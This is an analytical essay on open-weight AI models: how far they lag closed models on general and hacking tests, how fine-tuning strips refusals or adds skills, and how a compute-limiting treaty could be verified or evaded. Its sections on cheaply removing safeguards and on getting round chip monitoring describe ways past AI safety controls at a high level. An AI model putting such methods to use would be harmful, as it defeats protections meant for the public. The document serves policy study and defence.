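Most users will rent access to a model instead of buying the hardware to run it. Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own servers and charge by the token, often very little, so the price of hardware keeps hardly anyone from using the models. But the price does lead most users to go through a company, which can keep records and turn customers away.

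### The lag on general tests

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, was 64 days behind on release.

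By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes one, so any figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

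An average smooths out these jumps. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The group's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

Tests with published questions probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to questions they haven't seen.

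Open models haven't been steadily catching up either. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend in a popular graph, which implied that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. When Dborin averaged over 18 benchmarks instead, the lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's leading open model was still three months behind.

### The lag in hacking

General scores can hide differences in the abilities that matter most for misuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open and closed models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require more than ten years'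 experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, moving through about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a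 lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. But V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking, and repeated attempts don't help much with a step the model can't do at all. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so an attacker's actual costs may differ.

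AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI did not tune the open models for their best performance, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

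A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and before its weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

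The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores of 76 per cent for the leading American models, 32 for K3 and 24 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

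These results are consistent with AISI's July study, which measured the lag in months between an open model and the older closed model it matched. The joint test instead compared K3 with the best models of the day. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Such a jump widens the gap in skill immediately, but it lengthens the lag in months only if open models are slow to follow.

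K3 was weak at hacking even though it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser had alleged. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few of those answers to copy. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

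They did not slow it for long. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had been the first model able to do that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. On a broader set of tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

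In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months later. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

### Why the home computer is further behind

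The measurements so far cover models that need servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single home graphics card match the leading closed models within a year. Epoch's scores from 2026 are roughly consistent with that. In February, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and would take up about 18 GB at 4 bits, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

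Small models improve because developers find better training data and teach them to imitate larger models. But small models can store fewer facts, so they may know less about an obscure subject than a good score on reasoning problems suggests.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models need special hardware while others run on personal devices. No 2026 release is both a few months behind the best models and able to run on a laptop, although critics of a treaty often describe such models. Running an open model that is three to six months behind requires renting or buying a server, and the open models that run on a home computer are about a year behind.

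Much of the critics' argument still holds, because a year is a short time. Epoch's estimate does not cover hacking, but if small models follow the same pattern there, models running on home computers would match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities by about spring 2027.

### Using the lag to prepare

Some researchers accept that AI abilities will spread and argue that governments should use the time before they do to prepare. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The first developer to reach a new ability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls so quickly that many others can soon afford it. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability, governments should assume everyone will soon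 have it and strengthen their defences by then.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in opposing attempts to keep powerful models in few hands. They think such limits are hard to enforce and leave a society that relies on them with little protection once a model gets out. They prefer "resilience", meaning defences that work no matter who has the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but the recipient's email system can check where the message came from.

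Anthropic gave defenders a buffer of this kind in April 2026 by restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, and even publishing a fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by sending out fixes sooner, which takes weeks of work and doesn't require a treaty, but this doesn't help hospitals and factories with old machines that nobody updates.

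The blogger Scott Alexander is also willing to let open models spread for now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that they lag closed models by about six months and expects the gap to stay that size. If the closed models turn out to be safe, they could use those months to warn people about a dangerous open one and help plan a response. Alexander expects governments to ignore warnings about criminal misuse but act firmly after the first small disaster. He thinks AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before it made it a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that killed two people would be enough to bring a ban.

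Alexander concedes that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so possibly nobody will try one between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. A ban would also come after people had downloaded the models that prompted it. That matters little if those models are only slightly dangerous. But models' hacking ability rose suddenly in April 2026, and if their ability to help with biology rises the same way, the first open model to cause alarm could already be very dangerous.

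Preparation works only if it takes less time than the lag between closed and open models. A software company can repair a browser within six months, but defences against an engineered disease take far longer. The screening of DNA orders still has gaps more than fifteen years after the largest suppliers agreed on common rules. If a closed model that could guide a beginner through starting an epidemic appeared tomorrow, and open models matched it after the usual lag, they would arrive long before every supplier was checking its orders. Delaying their release would give defenders more time, so people who favour resilience also have a reason to want limits on release.

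## Fine-tuning: what modification by anyone changes

Most tests measure a model as its developer released it, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Fine-tuning can do two different things, which critics of a treaty often treat as a single problem. It can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which costs almost nothing. It can also teach the model harmful skills it lacked, but this takes data, expertise and much more computing power. When OpenAI tried to teach one of its own models such skills, the gains were fairly small.

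### Removing refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such late training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Someone who removes the wrapper therefore doesn't have to teach the model those abilities.

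Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on only ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, could break a model's safeguards (recounted in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The method worked on Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

Both models are weak by today's standards, but the problem has persisted. In July 2026 AISI wrote that refusal training is "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Its testers didn't need to reverse it when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks, because asking again a few times was enough.

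Some open models refuse so little that fine-tuning has hardly any refusals to remove. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

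Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. Gomes concludes from Qi's experiment that restricting open weights is misdirected, because any model that customers can fine-tune has the same weakness. That conclusion seems hasty, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, filter the modified model's output and close the customer's account. It may do these things badly, but it can improve them later, which the developer of a model can't do for copies people have already downloaded.

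### Adding abilities

OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of what fine-tuning can add before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which are probably better than what most attackers would have.

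The team first removed the model's refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general tests. The team trained this version further, once for biology and once for hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology when it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 on average and scored three to five points more than R1 with web search. The modified model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in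 laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning did even less for hacking. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The modified model mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time, misusing its tools or dropping a promising approach too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

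OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after such modification. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of unmodified gpt-oss, which OpenAI went on to release.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and from better use of web search. Neither made much difference in hacking, because the original model never refused hacking tasks and search rarely helped with them. This suggests that fine-tuning on an outsider's budget mainly brings out abilities a model already has.

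OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that attackers might build better tools around the model. The team also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which worked against OpenAI's interest because it probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was.

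The result also depends on how much training the developer has already done. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extensive training of the same kind before the experiment, which left less for an attacker to gain. Kimi K3 had far more room for improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the last stages of training. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro from which Moonshot had removed no hacking material solved 90.5 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

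So more training can turn a model that is mediocre at hacking into one that is strong at it. But Moonshot is one of the world's leading developers, and it trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task. A government or another large company might manage something similar with K3's published weights, while a small criminal group probably couldn't.

### Diluted uranium and unlocked browsers

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with the risk that someone will modify a legal item to make it dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state keep reactor fuel that it could enrich into bomb material, because enriching it would take a plant full of centrifuges.

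Diluting highly enriched uranium gives it a built-in safeguard of sorts. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The safeguard was useful because the buyer could have reversed the dilution only by enriching the uranium again, which would have been slow, expensive and fairly visible.

None of the nuclear, chemical or ozone treaties relied on a safeguard that the owner of a controlled item could remove at home for less than the price of a stamp. The closest historical case is Fortify, a free Australian program from the late 1990s that restored full-strength encryption to the weakened browser Netscape sold abroad. Fortify had little to add because much of the strong encryption was already in the browser. Removing a model's refusals similarly requires little new training.

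### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards hard to reverse, just as diluted uranium is hard to re-enrich. One approach is tamper-resistant training, which changes a finished model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore the unwanted ability. Researchers measure its strength partly by how many training steps it withstands, each a small adjustment of the weights.

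Methods meant to make a model's safeguards resist fine-tuning haven't held up well. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers have consistently undone them within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing when it meets harmful text. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

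A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own records might therefore disable the protection without noticing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that standard tests often miss this kind of accidental damage. A law against holding a model with weakened safeguards would punish some people who did not know they had weakened them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

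A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on a version filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A gentler filter passed some of the suspicious documents to a small AI model, which selected the ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

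The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. On questions about weapons-relevant biology, they did little better than guessing without a list of answers to choose from. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

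That attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so the computing would not deter many people, but O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the data might. The document collection they used and its test questions had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, although the collection covers only fairly harmless topics related to weapons. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help. This is a much higher barrier than Qi's ten examples, but it would not stop a government.

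Even after filtering, a model can use a fact it never learned if someone gives it a document containing that fact, for example through a web search. Circuit breaking helped against this, but every defence tested failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the document can also read it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but a beginner may still need help to understand a technical paper or combine several.

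The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how a model hundreds of times larger would behave. A stronger model might infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering out only part of the data doesn't seem to help much. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found no clear difference in biology.

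### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking depends partly on such facts and partly on skills that any good programmer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest public test of whether a developer can separate the two.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material mixed into its general data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and allowed it three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack.

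The filtered model, which is the one that was released, solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unfiltered version. K3 solved 33.3 per cent, so the extra training added about 57 percentage points without the filter and 48 with it. Filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The filtered model fails about twice as often as the unfiltered one, which would inconvenience an attacker, but an attacker with many targets can move on to the next. The model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests was the filtered one.

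K3.1 Pro isn't a fair test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned a lot about security. A developer that filtered its training data from the beginning might do better. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. Data for this fine-tuning would probably be easier to get than in biology, since security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of software flaws once vendors have fixed them.

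AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not promise to make the model harmless. Maier adds that, according to Moonshot, the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard allows more capable open models whenever someone releases a stronger closed model. If a closed model could break into power stations, Moonshot's standard could allow the release of an open model with the same ability, because the open model would not be the first.

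### Rules on behaviour and rules on release

A treaty could require every copy of a released model to refuse to help with weapons. Governments could enforce this against companies that run open models for customers, for example by making them add an external filter such as Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral released in 2026. But they could not enforce it against people who run their own copies, and licence terms have the same limitation. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

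Regulating modification itself wouldn't help much. As Gomes explains, European Union guidelines give someone who modifies a model a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count. If the EU lowered the threshold enough to include safeguard removal, the rule would also cover a huge number of harmless changes. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

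Even the attacker OpenAI imagined would be hard to spot. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, a million dollars pays for 400,000 chip-hours, or about 550 chips for a month. Baker, Kulp and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so this attacker's project would be smaller than those the checks were designed to catch.

A rule about which models developers may release avoids these problems, because inspectors can apply it while a known company still holds the only copies. OpenAI's experiment is a reasonable template for a pre-release test. Inspectors would have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might and give it web search and relevant documents. Testing only whether the unmodified model refuses requests would reveal very little about what people could do with it after release.

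The test can only estimate the worst case, because attackers may later find better data or methods, so a treaty would need a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 and the best available fine-tuning adds 10 points. The limit for an unmodified model should then be below 40, and how far below depends on how many more points a government could add than the testers did. After K3's improvement, negotiators might want a wide margin for hacking, but that would also block some models that nobody would ever have made dangerous.

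Negotiators would also have to decide whether to compare each new model with existing open models or with a fixed limit. OpenAI did both. Comparison with existing models is sensible for a single release, but if every release may be three points better than the last, ten releases can add thirty points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of danger.

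Developers currently mostly choose their own tests. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiers of openness based on the safety evidence a developer can show before release. In an international version, outside testers would need access to the weights before publication, enough computing power to imitate a well-funded attacker, and strong enough security to avoid leaking the model themselves.

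## A treaty that limits training and large-scale computing

Some supporters of a treaty would control the computing used to train strong models rather than the resulting model files, because a model that is never trained can't be released, copied or fine-tuned. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles. They think that an AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods, and they want to postpone it, for decades if necessary. They worry less about misuse of open-weight models, but their limits would apply to both open and closed models.

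### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

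OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, five times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing instead. They set the limits low to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

The draft would also require any group of chips with a combined speed greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all of these chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, so services like ChatGPT would continue.

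The draft would also forbid research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training over scattered computers, and improving AI chips. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The United States and China would run the agreement at first, each with a veto. To encourage other countries to join, members would share computing with one another but refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders. In an essay on countries that stay out, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of those countries' AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or host forbidden research abroad. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks and, as a last resort, air strikes on its data centres. The nuclear treaty has no such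 clause, but Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

### Checking what chips are doing

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI treaties. They divide verification into checking that known chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

For known chips, inspectors could keep accounts, much as they do for plutonium:

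unexplained computing = computing the chips could have done − computing used for verified work

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which can supply 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 700,000 chip-hours of declared work, the other 20,000 could hide about 3 × 10^22 FLOP of training, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. That much training would require permission but is far below the limit above which training is banned. A gap of the same size every month would add up to about a third of that limit in a year.

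To confirm declared work, inspectors could rerun samples of it on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. A model that answers questions sends out only text, but chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data at full speed but make the connection out of the group too slow for those corrections, though fast enough for text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust.

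Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy when the owner cooperates, but no one has systematically tested the method on an owner who disguises the work. Because many of these tools are unfinished, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous access to the chips and make owners switch off any that inspectors couldn't check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider switching off chips a reliable fallback, since someone can cut the power to a whole site at once.

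Hidden chips are harder to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could find groups of 1,000 chips, and they expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They propose a limit of 16 chips, and governments would depend on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers to enforce it.

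Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The draft borrows this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. The AI treaty's council would instead have to approve each inspection by consensus. Since the council would start with only the United States and China, either could block a search of its own territory. The other country would still have its spies and satellites, but it couldn't settle its suspicion.

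### Who makes and owns the chips

Tracking new chips is the most promising part of the plan, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them, mostly with a process that only two or three of its plants can run. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. By comparison, 22 countries produced CFCs when negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

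Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that it isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip plants.

Ownership is concentrated as well. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Gomes cites Epoch's 2025 estimate that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

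A treaty between Washington, Beijing and a few of their trading partners could therefore cover nearly all of the world's AI computing. But with a training limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, even a tiny share of chips outside the treaty could be enough to break it. Gomes describes an American case against smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, or 0.03 per cent of the world's total. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they could finish a forbidden 10^24 FLOP run in under five days.

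No one outside government knows how many chips someone violating the treaty could collect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Small companies probably use most of these for ordinary work, and a government can demand records that researchers can't see. But the uncertainty in the estimate is thousands of times larger than the group of chips that the draft treaty would let people keep.

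Chinese companies such as Huawei also make AI chips. This would be a smaller problem if China joined the treaty, because inspectors could monitor its chip factories as they would TSMC's. If China stayed out, or joined and later left, its chip industry would be the main way around the treaty. Ansari finds that experts disagree about how good that industry is. One describes China as generations behind in important manufacturing steps, while another finds that its recent chips are approaching Western designs. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own chips faster.

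Distributed training may be a more serious threat. Computers in several places each train a copy of the model for a while, then combine what the copies have learned. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. Ten groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay outside monitored sites, could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about six months if distributing the work didn't slow them down. The chips would cost about $5 million. The draft forbids owners to link small groups like this, but the ban can be enforced only if someone detects the link.

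Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of distributed computing everywhere. This would be a strong objection if distributed training worked as well as training in one place. Nobody has yet shown that distributed training can produce models that match the strongest ones, which still require thousands of specialised chips.

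### How the limits wear out

The plan's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The largest group of chips that people could keep outside monitored sites shows how quickly this matters. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. At 40 per cent of top speed, the calculation is:

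16 chips × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year

At that rate a forbidden 10^24 run would take five years, which few people would attempt. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50 per cent of top speed and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast.

They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a one-year training run started in later years would match an ever larger run done with today's methods.

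| When a one-year run on 16 H100s begins | Equivalent with today's methods, at 40 per cent of top speed | Equivalent on the draft's faster assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| In 1 year | 6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| In 18 months | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| In 2 years | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| In 3 years | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

After about 18 months, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could start a training run that would, within a year, reach an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Under the draft's faster assumptions, they could start after only eight months. Kembery estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls a thousandfold in five years, or nearly fourfold a year, which would let them start even sooner.

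Negotiators could keep lowering the limit on chips, but not for long. To keep the same cap on AI ability, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after a year and to one after two and a half years. Soon after that, the limit would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Ansari cites a similar argument by Puri that training limits low enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless research and business.

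More efficient training methods could also let a hidden stock of chips do more training even as it shrinks. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as old chips failed, like the stock of gas in old refrigerators. But if a fifth of 1,000 hidden chips failed each year while training methods became three times as efficient, after one year the remaining 800 could do as much training as 2,400 could before.

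The threefold rate is an average, and small groups of chips may not get all of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the draft's authors, cites evidence that the benefit of some of the most important new methods depends on the scale of training. The average also includes sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress.

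### Restricting research

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Finke, who discusses when governments could relax such a treaty, agrees that limiting computing alone would not pause AI, because better methods and data would keep improving the models. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on the strongest models to 1–10 per cent of its former level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the 18 months in the calculation would become about 15 years.

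That guess assumes that most researchers would obey the law. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to leading models, few enough for governments to interview and keep in touch with many of them. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban and related measures, including resident auditors in AI companies, rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations and software that reviews a company's code for forbidden methods. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center partly to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

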